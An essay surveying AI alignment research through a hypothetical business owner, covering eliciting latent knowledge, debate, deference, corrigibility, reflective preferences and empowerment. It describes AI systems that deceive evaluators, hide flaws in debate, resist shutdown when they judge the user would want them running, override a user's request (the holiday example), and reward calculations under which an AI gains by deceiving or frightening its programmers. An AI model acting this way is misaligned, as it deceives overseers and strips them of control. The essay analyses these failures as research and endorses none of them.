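Developers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stayed accurate in harder ones. But this training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. When the thief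 leaves a convincing picture, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. In the training cases, what people believe is also true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score.

Errors in human labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and get 50 wrong. A direct translator that answers every case correctly disagrees with those 50 labels and scores 99.5%. A perfect human simulator repeats the mistakes and scores 100%, so training favours the simulator.

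Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned both observations into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one most likely to be true according to the AI's model of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an AI can learn, then every AI that is fully capable at the training task is dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favor some equally capable AIs over others can still produce a dishonest one, though it won't necessarily do so. The theorems cover only training that depends on how the AI behaves, so they don't rule out methods that examine its internal workings.

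Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies and found a possible failure for each. More cameras would help, but an AI clever enough to fool one camera might also fool the others. AI assistants could teach people more, so that they could label harder cases, but explaining something may be much harder than learning it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might be far more expensive to train if it also had to explain why a given protein folds as it does. Developers could also favour simple reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. This stops working if the AI's concepts are so unlike human ones that the dictionary has to be longer than the model of human reasoning.

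These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of one plausible AI on which it would fail, so the failures they describe may never occur in practice. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could meet even this strict standard. People are still looking for one that works well enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, proposes showing a model many levels of oversight during training, in the hope that it will then answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

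### The inscrutable accelerator

People could also try to judge each plan on its merits instead of asking an AI for the truth. In a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and judge the AI by how it turns out, as the company run on metrics does. Or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

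How much Alice loses by refusing a plan she doesn't understand depends on what everyone else is doing. If all property were perfectly secure, she could refuse every such plan and live comfortably off a firm that grew more slowly. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competition is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because those who develop technology faster end up with more of the world's unclaimed resources. He then added that people would be impatient for nicer things even without competition, and guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain.

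#### Evaluating the design through debate

People might avoid the dilemma by using AI to help evaluate the design. Christiano suggested a debate in which one AI defends the design and another attacks it. The critic can choose any line of attack, the defender can answer, and they continue until they reach a point small enough for a person to judge. If a skilled critic still loses, people have some reason to think that no other attack would have worked.

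*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and after a few more exchanges the dispute comes down to which version of a library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and this happens six times, the debate follows a single path to one claim, whereas a complete check would cover a million.

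Debate still requires some human understanding. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on one such research programme, the speaker hopes that every answer people rely on will rest on something a human fully understood. Alice would only have to understand the small piece of the plan that the debaters ended up disputing.

However, a dishonest debater can make that piece impossible to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose an AI defends a bad design with a 1,000-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The critic can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but any step it picks is almost certainly fine. The judge can't just reject every long argument the critic distrusts, because correct arguments are often long too.

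Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so hiding a mistake no longer helps the prover. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power.

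To be safe, the protocol has to reject some good arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a design works only if 100 independent claims are all true. It has about a 90% chance of working if each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, but only about a 37% chance if each is 99% likely. People can't reliably tell 99% from 99.9% on questions of judgement, so a protocol that depends on their judgement should reject the argument, and this one does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable because such arguments deserve suspicion. But if the only available argument for the accelerator is unstable, people will again turn down a good design.

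It's also uncertain how large a knowledge gap debate can bridge. Christiano asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine someone who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists about an experiment. He could see how it might work but found it "an incredibly intimidating prospect", and thought society did not have a great record of bridging gaps of that size. By 2020 he doubted that debate alone would be enough, because AI would eventually have knowledge that no such procedure could bring out.

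#### Correct verdicts that still mislead

A debate that always reaches the right verdict can still leave the judge poorly informed. There are usually many honest ways to win, and they leave the judge knowing different things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that has a hidden objective besides winning. The debater picks a strategy that serves the hidden objective from among those that keep its chance of winning above some threshold.

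Holland and colleagues work through a narrow case, in which a debater slightly shades the probabilities it reports to convey information unrelated to the question. Small distortions don't change who wins, but the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent distortion across several rounds reduces this but gives the judge more work. They don't show that a debater could talk a person into a false belief this way. Still, if Alice relied on such debates for years, every verdict could be right while an AI with its own agenda chose which facts she heard about. An AI that was really on her side would not have such an agenda.

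### When to defer to an AI's judgement

If Alice can't judge a plan even with help, she can take her AI's word for it. Philosophers have long discussed when it is rational to do this with human experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) considers the view that the judgement of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this view is the AI's track record. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right 95% of the time and Alice 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the AI will be right in about 89% of those cases. If Alice can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she does best by never overruling the AI.

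Lange rejects complete deference, partly because the AI may have missed something the person knows, and because an AI gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal when a human expert doesn't know enough to answer. He proposes that people defer by default except when the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

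The first of these exceptions is a serious problem for Alice. She can build up a track record only from questions whose answers she later learns. The direct translator and the human simulator would have equally good records on those questions, and would differ only on ones she can't check. Her AI's success at forecasting pump sales is therefore weak evidence that it will answer honestly when she asks who controls her firm. By Lange's rule, she should withhold deference on the questions where she has nothing else to rely on. She may not do so in practice, since people defer to whatever seems more capable than they are. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links that impression to seeing an AI's reasoning written out step by step.

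Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* assumes that people will have to defer to AI because checking everything will become too slow. It sets demanding conditions for the AI, which must not be secretly working against the people it serves. The AI must also pursue their interests faithfully on large, vague tasks whose results nobody can check, and have good judgement in areas where it gets little feedback. The post recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable AI is harder to oversee. It also recommends that humans keep control of long-run decisions about values.

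The first AI would only have to be good enough to work on making its successors more trustworthy, and they would do the same for theirs. The post calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Its author thinks that an AI that started out well would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. But getting a good start is the difficult part, and people would have to judge whether they had succeeded just as they were giving up checking the AI's work.

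### If the AI is honest

Now suppose that Alice's AI is fully intent-aligned and that she wants the truth from it. She asks whether she could still replace it. If it knows the combined effect of the 300 contracts, it tells her, and she can have it renegotiate them without reading any herself. Her inability to check what the AI knows no longer harms her when the AI can explain the facts in words she understands. A human simulator would have told her that all was well, but it isn't intent-aligned, because it isn't trying to give her what she asked for.

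Inaccessible information therefore doesn't refute the claim that people with aligned AI would keep their influence. The argument is partly about whether people can get aligned AI, or know that they have it, without understanding what it does. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, said that there is nothing inherently bad about a world that only AI understands. He compared it to an Amazon warehouse, where he doesn't know what goes on but trusts that someone has a reason for it. But he expects people who understand less to rely more on training AI by its measured results, and on using AI to monitor other AI. Training on results can reward an AI for tampering with the measurements. So a loss of understanding could make alignment harder to achieve, even though an already aligned AI would make up for that loss.

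People may need to be told surprisingly little. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want honest answers only to ordinary questions that people already understand. They imagine an AI that knows about viruses serving people who think that flu comes from bad air, or miasma. The AI doesn't have to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it can agree that miasma was present, since that is their word for whatever causes such outbreaks. But if someone poisoned the guests, it mustn't blame miasma. Similarly, people could let an AI build a factory in Tanzania that they don't understand, as long as it would tell them if the factory was making drones to kill them. They hope that an AI that kept people safe on these terms would give them time to work out the harder questions later.

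Whether Alice controls her firm is less clear-cut than whether a diamond is in a vault. Her AI might honestly tell her that she can dismiss it whenever she likes, but that doing so would cost the firm 40% of its value, up from 10% a year ago. She would then have to decide whether she is still in control.

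## AI that serves what people would want on reflection

If Alice can't decide whether she still controls her firm, her AI could act on what she would decide after thinking it over. Wei Dai objected that a deferential AI will defer to its user's mistakes, and in the 2019 discussion under paulfchristiano's post, Dai counted failing to grasp a subtle strategy as one such mistake. This suggests that Alice's AI may have to go by her considered judgment, because an AI that respects all her mistakes will lose to rivals that use strategies she can't follow.

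Dai compared her position to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may notice that your opponent keeps getting the better squares without knowing where to move in response. Your only option is to let your own AI choose your moves, playing to win regardless of your ideas about how to win.

Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind serves a person's short-term preferences on reflection. Alice may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so her wish to be in control has to mean control as she would judge it if she knew the facts and had thought about them, not just as it looks to her today. The same is true of her wish to be well informed.

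This answers the chess example. A player wants to win, so an AI that finds a winning move gives her what she wants, even if she would have picked a different move. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and nobody has settled what counts as success in Alice's life.

### Six meanings of "short" and "long"

Christiano's reply puzzled several readers because "short-term" suggests an AI that does what its user asks and considers nothing beyond the request. Issa Rice listed six things the words "short" and "long" could mean and asked which ones Christiano intended.

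| What the words describe | "Short" | "Long" | What Christiano meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | What happens soon | What happens in the distant future | Short |
| What the AI judges | The next action | Progress towards an open-ended goal | Short |
| Reflection | What the person wants now | What they would want after much thought | Long |
| Search | A limited search for plans | A search that finds surprising plans | Neither: this is how capable the AI is |
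| Form of the aim | "Whatever Alice wants" | The particular things Alice wants | Neither: his AI could have either form |
| Human grasp | The person can understand the plan | The person can only evaluate it | Neither |

Dai's objection holds against an AI that serves only what Alice wants now, or takes only steps she understands. Christiano's AI has neither limit. It might consider only which contracts to sign this week, but sign the ones Alice would choose after a year of study. Dai and Christiano therefore disagreed less than it seemed about whether such an AI could compete. Some of the confusion came from Christiano's earlier use of "narrow" and "short-term" as synonyms, for which he apologised.

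Another commenter, abramdemski, asked whether an AI that cared only about the near future might conclude that people want junk food. On reflection people do like the taste, and they avoid it only for the sake of their later health. Christiano answered that he ranks near-term outcomes partly by what they lead to. He had in mind short-term preferences for things like control, knowledge and resources, which people want largely because of what they can do with them later.

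### When the AI overrules its user

This reply has a drawback. Rice pointed out that the purpose of reflection is to change one's mind, so an AI that follows Alice's reflective preferences is likely to annoy the actual Alice.

*The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post about people whose own wants conflict, imagines someone asking an AI to suggest a holiday destination for them and their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that they are staying in the relationship only because they fear living alone. It books somewhere horrible so that the couple will fight and break up. The AI might even be right about the person, but most people would say it had betrayed its user.

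Christiano defends this approach by saying that he would rather have an AI that satisfies his actual preferences than any other kind. Idealised reflection is the best way he knows to find out what those preferences are, though he accepts that it could fail. For instance, his reflective self might turn out to be selfish, with values opposed to his current ones.

The conflict is sharpest when a person wants to switch the AI off. Dai noted that if Christiano's AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist her attempt to switch it off. Christiano thought this would rarely be a problem in practice. He argued that if the AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough to follow this kind of argument, we should expect it to be right on average when it resists correction.

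An off switch has to work when the AI is wrong about what its user wants, even if the AI is usually right. Suppose Alice's AI ignores 100 orders to stop and is right to do so 95 times. In the other five, it has probably misread her. Dai listed several ways this could happen. The AI might learn correctly that Alice wants to be able to stop it, but reflect on her behalf in a way she would reject. Or it might start from a wrong picture of her mind, so that even good reasoning leads to conclusions she wouldn't reach.

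### An off switch that works regardless

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, uses the word "corrigibility" for something stricter. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it meets at least these conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
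3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

None of these depends on what the programmers would want on reflection. If they press the button, the AI stops, even if they will regret it.

This is surprisingly hard to build into an AI that maximises some measure of success. Suppose that running normally is worth 100 to the AI, and that there is a 50% chance its programmers will press the off button. The designers also give it a reward *c* for shutting down when the button is pressed. Deceiving the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10%, but the effort would reduce the value of running to 90. Behaving honestly is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c*, and deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1*c*, so the AI does better by deceiving them whenever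 *c* is below 77.5. A large reward is also dangerous. If the AI could raise the chance of a press to 90% by frightening its programmers, again reducing the value of running to 90, it would do so whenever *c* was above 102.5.

Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist in general. In their simplest model, designers can avoid both problems by setting the reward equal to the most the AI could get by running normally, which is 100 here. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the button either way. But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its button has no reason to repair it, so it can still fail the third condition. None of the designs in their paper meets every requirement, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still calls corrigibility an open problem. It also notes that AI systems that look at most one step ahead are often corrigible but perform worse, so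 Dai's worry about competition also applies to the stricter kind of corrigibility.

Christiano uses the word more broadly in a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*. His corrigible AI helps people find and fix mistakes in it, stay informed, clarify what they want, and remain in effective control of their resources. It turns off when someone presses the button because that is what the person wants, so nobody has to balance its rewards. He thinks a rough model of people is enough for this, since it isn't hard to predict that they don't want to be lied to. Such an AI can also work out that its users would like the model to be better. Christiano therefore thinks that an AI that starts out close enough to corrigible will tend to become more so.

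According to the same post, an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values becomes the overseer's adversary if it is even slightly wrong about those values. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI tasked with maximising people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The AI would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

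In the 2019 discussion, Christiano suggested that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases as a safeguard, even where people on reflection would prefer something else. Alice's AI would then choose among contracts using its best guess about what she would want on reflection, but stop when she told it to. This seems the best compromise available. She will sometimes halt a good plan, but she can still stop the AI if it has misunderstood her. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give this kind of arrangement some formal support. They define a version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and show that an AI with this property shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy, and avoids harming its user.

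In their account, corrigibility also requires that the AI not influence its overseer inappropriately. But a rival who can talk Alice into giving a bad order doesn't have to corrupt her AI.

### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano's larger hope is that aligned AI will give people time to reflect for themselves. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to hand power to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever beliefs spread best. People could in theory agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but the truce would have to cover economic growth as well as war, because growth also gives one side an advantage.

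Christiano therefore proposes to separate competing from working out what one wants. Suppose Alice has a rival called Bob. Their AI systems compete for resources and keep both of them safe, while Alice and Bob spend their time learning, talking and living much as people do now. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, each tells their AI how to use the resources it has gained. It doesn't matter that Alice can't follow the competition, because she would contribute almost nothing to it and has more important things to think about.

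#### Persuasion

Alice can't work out what she wants alone. She needs other people's experience and criticism, and she has to talk to Bob to settle their differences. But Bob can use those conversations to manipulate her, by choosing which facts to mention or by playing on her fears. Since her AI does what she wants, changing what she wants could be worth as much to him as stealing her firm.

paulfchristiano's list of ways that strategy-stealing can fail includes this one. People could defend themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but he expects many to refuse, because losing touch with other people is much more costly than staying away from physical danger. He also worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. He imagines that someone runs a brute-force search for arguments and finds one that convinces people to make the universe as complex as possible.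 He wouldn't conclude that it was fine for them to do so just because an argument had persuaded them.

Intent alignment doesn't solve this problem, and Christiano doesn't claim a clean solution. Alice and Bob could agree not to manipulate each other, or they could think separately for a long time and then meet again. But when they meet, neither can be sure the other hasn't spent that time preparing to win the argument. Fear of manipulation also gives each a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, which might mean relying on AI they don't trust.

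#### Thinking without consequences

Competition's great advantage for deliberation is that it punishes some kinds of bad thinking. A firm that is badly wrong about its customers goes bankrupt. If Alice's resources no longer depend on how well she reasons, she could talk herself into something absurd and spend a fortune on it without anyone overtaking her. Christiano finds the loss of this check frightening, although on balance he still favours separating deliberation from competition. He suggests that careful people could imitate the check by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they endorse those choices anyway.

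Dai was much more worried. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because countries conquered others or feared being conquered. Individuals also think and argue partly to win status, jobs and allies. If AI takes over the competition for these things, it isn't clear what will motivate people to reason well, and their standards could drift as clothing fashions do.

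Dai guessed that bad deliberation would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Neither has much evidence for his guess. Dai thought that standards of public argument were getting worse at the time, but he didn't claim direct evidence that such a decline could be permanent. Christiano thinks the main danger among the avoidable mistakes is that people will use AI to lock in a bad view before they have a chance to abandon it, so he is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Such a restriction would protect Alice even if she didn't notice her mistake at the time, because she or her heirs could still correct it later.

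#### Agreements that come too late

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with nearly everything. While neither knows who will win, both would gladly sign an agreement that leaves the loser a fifth. But their AI systems compete much faster than the two of them can negotiate. Alice wins before they have agreed on the wording, and she no longer has a selfish reason to sign.

If they hurry, they might bind themselves to terms that neither has thought through. Christiano suggests that they might first agree on something small, such as not looking at the results until they have reached a proper settlement. Or they could promise to divide everything later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to while they were still ignorant. Here it helps Alice not to know how the competition is going, but she has to know early on that there is a deadline.

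#### When there is nothing to ask about

One reader of Christiano's proposal raised the more basic objection that what the operator intends may not be well defined in a strange enough situation. Suppose Bob's AI offers to merge the two firms into an entity with no owners, where Alice would have a kind of standing that is neither a share nor a vote. She told her AI to keep her in control, but nothing she has ever thought settles whether this would count as control. Her AI can't infer an intention that doesn't exist, so it has to ask her. Competition then forces her to deliberate in a hurry, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

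Rivals have a reason to create such situations, because people are easiest to surprise when events don't fit their concepts. Alice's AI could turn down every offer she has no view about, but then it could use only strategies that fit what she already thinks. This would handicap it much as Dai described at the start.

### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Christiano and colleagues suggest how an AI could have a definite aim even though its user can't evaluate the distant future. In their example, the user, Alice, judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours. Her AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a slightly different Alice tomorrow, and she can ask it what happened to each Alice. Other things being equal, she prefers one who had dinner to one who missed it. She picks the version she would most like to hand her decisions to, or another person if she thinks that person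 wiser. Whoever she picks then chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on. After many steps, the latest delegate has had time to learn things that today's Alice can't understand. Under this proposal, the AI should do now what it predicts that delegate would approve of.

In practice the AI would have to predict the whole chain, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to know in detail what the later delegates will think. It only has to realise that almost any future Alice will be glad to be alive and well, and to have influence she can still decide how to use. An unaligned AI that gathers resources for its own future copies faces a similar prediction problem, so they hope an equally capable aligned AI could manage too. They also assume that the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy relatively easily while it pursues influence on their behalf.

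Small mistakes can add up over a long chain. If Alice has a one in ten thousand chance each day of handing over to someone who has gone seriously wrong, the chain has about a 69% chance (0.9999³⁶⁵⁰) of still being sound after ten years. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of risk unavoidable. People have always changed day by day, and they can be as cautious about that process with AI as they were without it.

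#### The advert

Some changes can't be caught by judging one day at a time, because nothing looks wrong on any single day. In the report's example, a person watches a ten-second advert made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them.

Christiano and colleagues start from the fact that Alice doesn't know how adverts affect her values, so beforehand she has no preference about which one she sees. Suppose there are 1,000 possible adverts. In 999 of the resulting futures she later thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad, and in one she approves of it. Her AI can give that approval little weight without having to detect that manipulation caused it. The method depends on manipulation being rare unless someone deliberately causes it.

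The researchers admit that the idea needs much more work, and they describe a case in which it fails. People might slowly go mad in most of the atmospheres they could breathe without immediate harm. An AI that averaged over all these atmospheres would treat madness as the normal result of deliberation. So the AI would also need to favour conditions like those humans are adapted to.

Averaging also discards rare insights along with rare manipulations. Suppose one book in a thousand would persuade Alice, for good reasons, that her firm treats its workers badly. The 999 versions of her who read something else would outvote the one who read that book. To distinguish the book from the advert, somebody has to judge whether Alice's reasons for changing her mind are good.

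### What the ants would have wanted

So far the person and the AI have been able to talk to each other. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a much wider gap by imagining memoirs by humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts.

In one memoir the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as ants might ask them to. They never study disease, so when an epidemic comes they don't know how to respond. In another they understand the fungus that is killing the colonies, but they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the others but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. These humans fail in the way Dai predicted, because they can use only strategies that the beings they serve can follow.

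In the last memoir, the humans serve what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council was divided, and nobody can ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question of what they would want has an answer, because ants that understood space travel would have to be very different from the ants we know. If the council gave up and maximised ant pleasure minus ant pain instead, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

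Conitzer acknowledges that the comparison may not fit the AI that many researchers have in mind, because people could perhaps follow even a very capable AI's reasoning with enough effort and help. He is sceptical, noting that people still don't grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. But he assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, whereas the chain of delegates allows people to change. A wiser Alice may well exist one day and can tell her AI that it guessed wrong, whereas no ant will ever understand spaceships, so nobody can find out whether the council was right. The AI therefore has a strong reason to rely on its predictions of Alice as little as it can, and to keep her able to reflect for herself.

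#### One person with several sets of wants

Even then, there may be more than one answer to what Alice would want. *The self-unalignment problem* models a person as a set of parts with different wants and a process that turns those wants into actions. "What Alice wants" could mean the output of that process, the wants of the separate parts, or the result of a better bargain between them. Someone who asks an AI to make them more productive may get an AI that makes them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art, since these take up attention that could go to work. That AI obeys the request but overrides the parts of the person that didn't make the request. The AI that books the terrible holiday makes the opposite mistake by acting on one of the person's hidden wishes instead of what they decided to ask for.

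More reflection doesn't necessarily fix this, since the result can depend on how the reflection works. The post cites a theorem by Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine serves them so that no party could do better without another doing worse, it must give priority over time to whoever's beliefs best predict what it observes. Suppose Alice's commercial side forecasts well, while the side of her that loves her home town is sentimental and often wrong about facts. An AI that combined the two this way would gradually turn her into someone who cares mostly about pumps. She might not see her bad forecasts as a reason to care less about the town.

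### What Alice still has to understand

Alice can leave the 3,000 supply contracts to her AI because the best order for renegotiating them depends on facts about other firms, and she gains nothing by knowing those facts herself. But what would make her town a good place to grow up in depends partly on her. Her AI can tell her the options and predict what she would say about them. If it acts on that prediction and she never forms a view, she is in much the same position as the ants.

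Forming that view takes some knowledge of the world. She can't decide what she wants for the town's children without some idea of the lives open to them. That is far less than she would need to know to run the firm, and she doesn't have to learn it as fast as the market moves. She needs her AI to explain the choices honestly, to protect her from people who want to make up her mind for her, and to avoid commitments she couldn't undo.

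## AI that aims to keep people's options open

An AI that avoids commitments Alice couldn't undo only has to leave her able to choose later. This seems to avoid the problem with serving her preferences on reflection, because nobody has to predict where her thinking will end up. It also seems to mean that she doesn't need to follow what is happening to her firm today, because she can decide what to do with her resources once she knows more.

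Christiano has said he would be happy with AI that gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and that kept their options open in the meantime. He also wants people to choose when and how AI takes part in that thinking, rather than be pushed into it by competition.

The value of an open option depends on what Alice will learn before she chooses. Suppose she can build her town a school or a clinic but not both. One will turn out to be worth 10 to her and the other 2, but she has no idea which. If she builds today, she can expect 6. If she waits a year and finds out, she gets 10, minus perhaps 1 for the delay, so waiting gains her 3. But if she understands the town no better after a year, she can expect only 5. Keeping options open postpones her need to understand, but someone she trusts still has to learn enough to choose well.

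### How an aligned AI could use options up

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even if Alice wants to keep her options and her AI does what she wants, the AI must also be asked to preserve them, because AI can change what people intend. People form their intentions partly in response to their surroundings, and a powerful AI would be a large part of those surroundings. An AI that seeks people's approval may get it more easily by making them simpler and more predictable than by solving the problems they started with. People might not notice, because their sense of being in control is unreliable.

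Mitelut and colleagues define agency as a person's future ability to choose among goals that promote their well-being. The person needs several valuable goals to choose from, and has to be able to achieve the one they pick. Their formula for a person's agency at time *t* is

*F*ₜ = Σᵢ *f*(*g*ᵢ,ₜ),

where *f* scores each available goal *g*ᵢ by what it would contribute to long-term well-being and how well the person can achieve it. An AI that preserves agency works out what each action would do to this total, and weighs that separately from how much people would like the action. In the fuller version, it adds up the effects on everyone.

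A simple total would let a large gain on one goal outweigh the loss of all the others. Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply the new score of any goal that has become worse by a penalty factor. But as written, the penalty doesn't prevent such a trade. Suppose a school, a park and a factory each score 10 for Alice, and a plan raises the factory to 40 but makes the other two impossible. The total rises from 30 to 40. The penalty factor multiplies two scores of zero, so it changes nothing, and the AI still approves the plan. A penalty on the size of each loss would work better.

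#### The simulation

To show how options might disappear, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each option, the person chose all four about equally often over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI that identified the option that was currently most valuable and recommended it, which made that option slightly more attractive. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

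The nudges matter so much because they all push the same way. Random influences mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them, each one unit up or down, typically add up to about 100 units. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 units in the same direction add up to 50. The AI can also favour an option that is no better than the others. In a separate run, it only watched a person choose at random among four equally good options, yet it ranked one of them best 31% of the time and another 18%, because the rewards from some options varied more than others.

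An AI that used only the person's starting values did less damage, though options still disappeared. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option preserved the choices much better. But the researchers assumed that a recommendation makes an option more attractive. The simulation shows how fast this effect could accumulate, but doesn't measure how strong it is in real life.

People might also dispute whether this AI is intent-aligned. Under Christiano's broad idea of corrigibility, an AI that noticed it was narrowing Alice's choices would tell her or stop. The simulated AI doesn't keep track of its effect on people's choices, but it isn't trying to narrow them, and an intent-aligned AI can make that kind of mistake. Asking it to track people's options separately would at least make it check whether it is narrowing them.

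### Measuring options in bits

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster gave an early version of the aim of keeping options open, quoted in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014): "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." To preserve options, an AI needs some way to measure them. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a formal measure called empowerment, meant as a general-purpose motive for an organism or robot with no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the appeal with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

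Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between what an agent does, *A*, and what its sensors register afterwards, *S*:

𝔈 = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*).

*H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before learning what the agent did, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, because empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it is likely to do.

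Suppose Alice has eight possible plans for an empty plot of land, and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. If she picked one at random, an observer would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and none after learning her choice. So her empowerment is 3 bits. If the outcome were random regardless of her choice, her empowerment would be zero.

Now suppose she can see only whether the plot ends up with something she would call a school. Her sensors can then register only two results, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This holds however many of the eight plans count as schools, as long as some do and some don't.

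Alice has lost 2 bits, even though nothing about the land has changed. If four of the plans lead to schools, her AI or a rival could swap one for another without her noticing. She has no preference among them that could affect what happens, so it is hard to say she influences which one gets built. The difference may still matter to her, since one school might be on poisoned ground. If her AI honestly tells her this in words she understands, she can tell that school from the others and regains some of what she lost.

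Researchers disagree about whether to count options that a person can't recognise. Salge and colleagues use "empowerment" to cover both control and the ability to sense it. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so it can't perceive the effect of pushing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to pick out the parts of the future the agent wants to control. Other researchers measure the effect on the world, and by that measure Alice has 3 bits even if she can't tell any of the outcomes apart. An AI that used this second measure could report that her influence was intact even if she had no idea what she was choosing.

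#### Useless switches and swapped labels

Options may be easy to recognise and still be worthless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can offer a person one of two things. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other is real help, which lets the person reach any one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore offers the switches and leaves all four goals out of reach.

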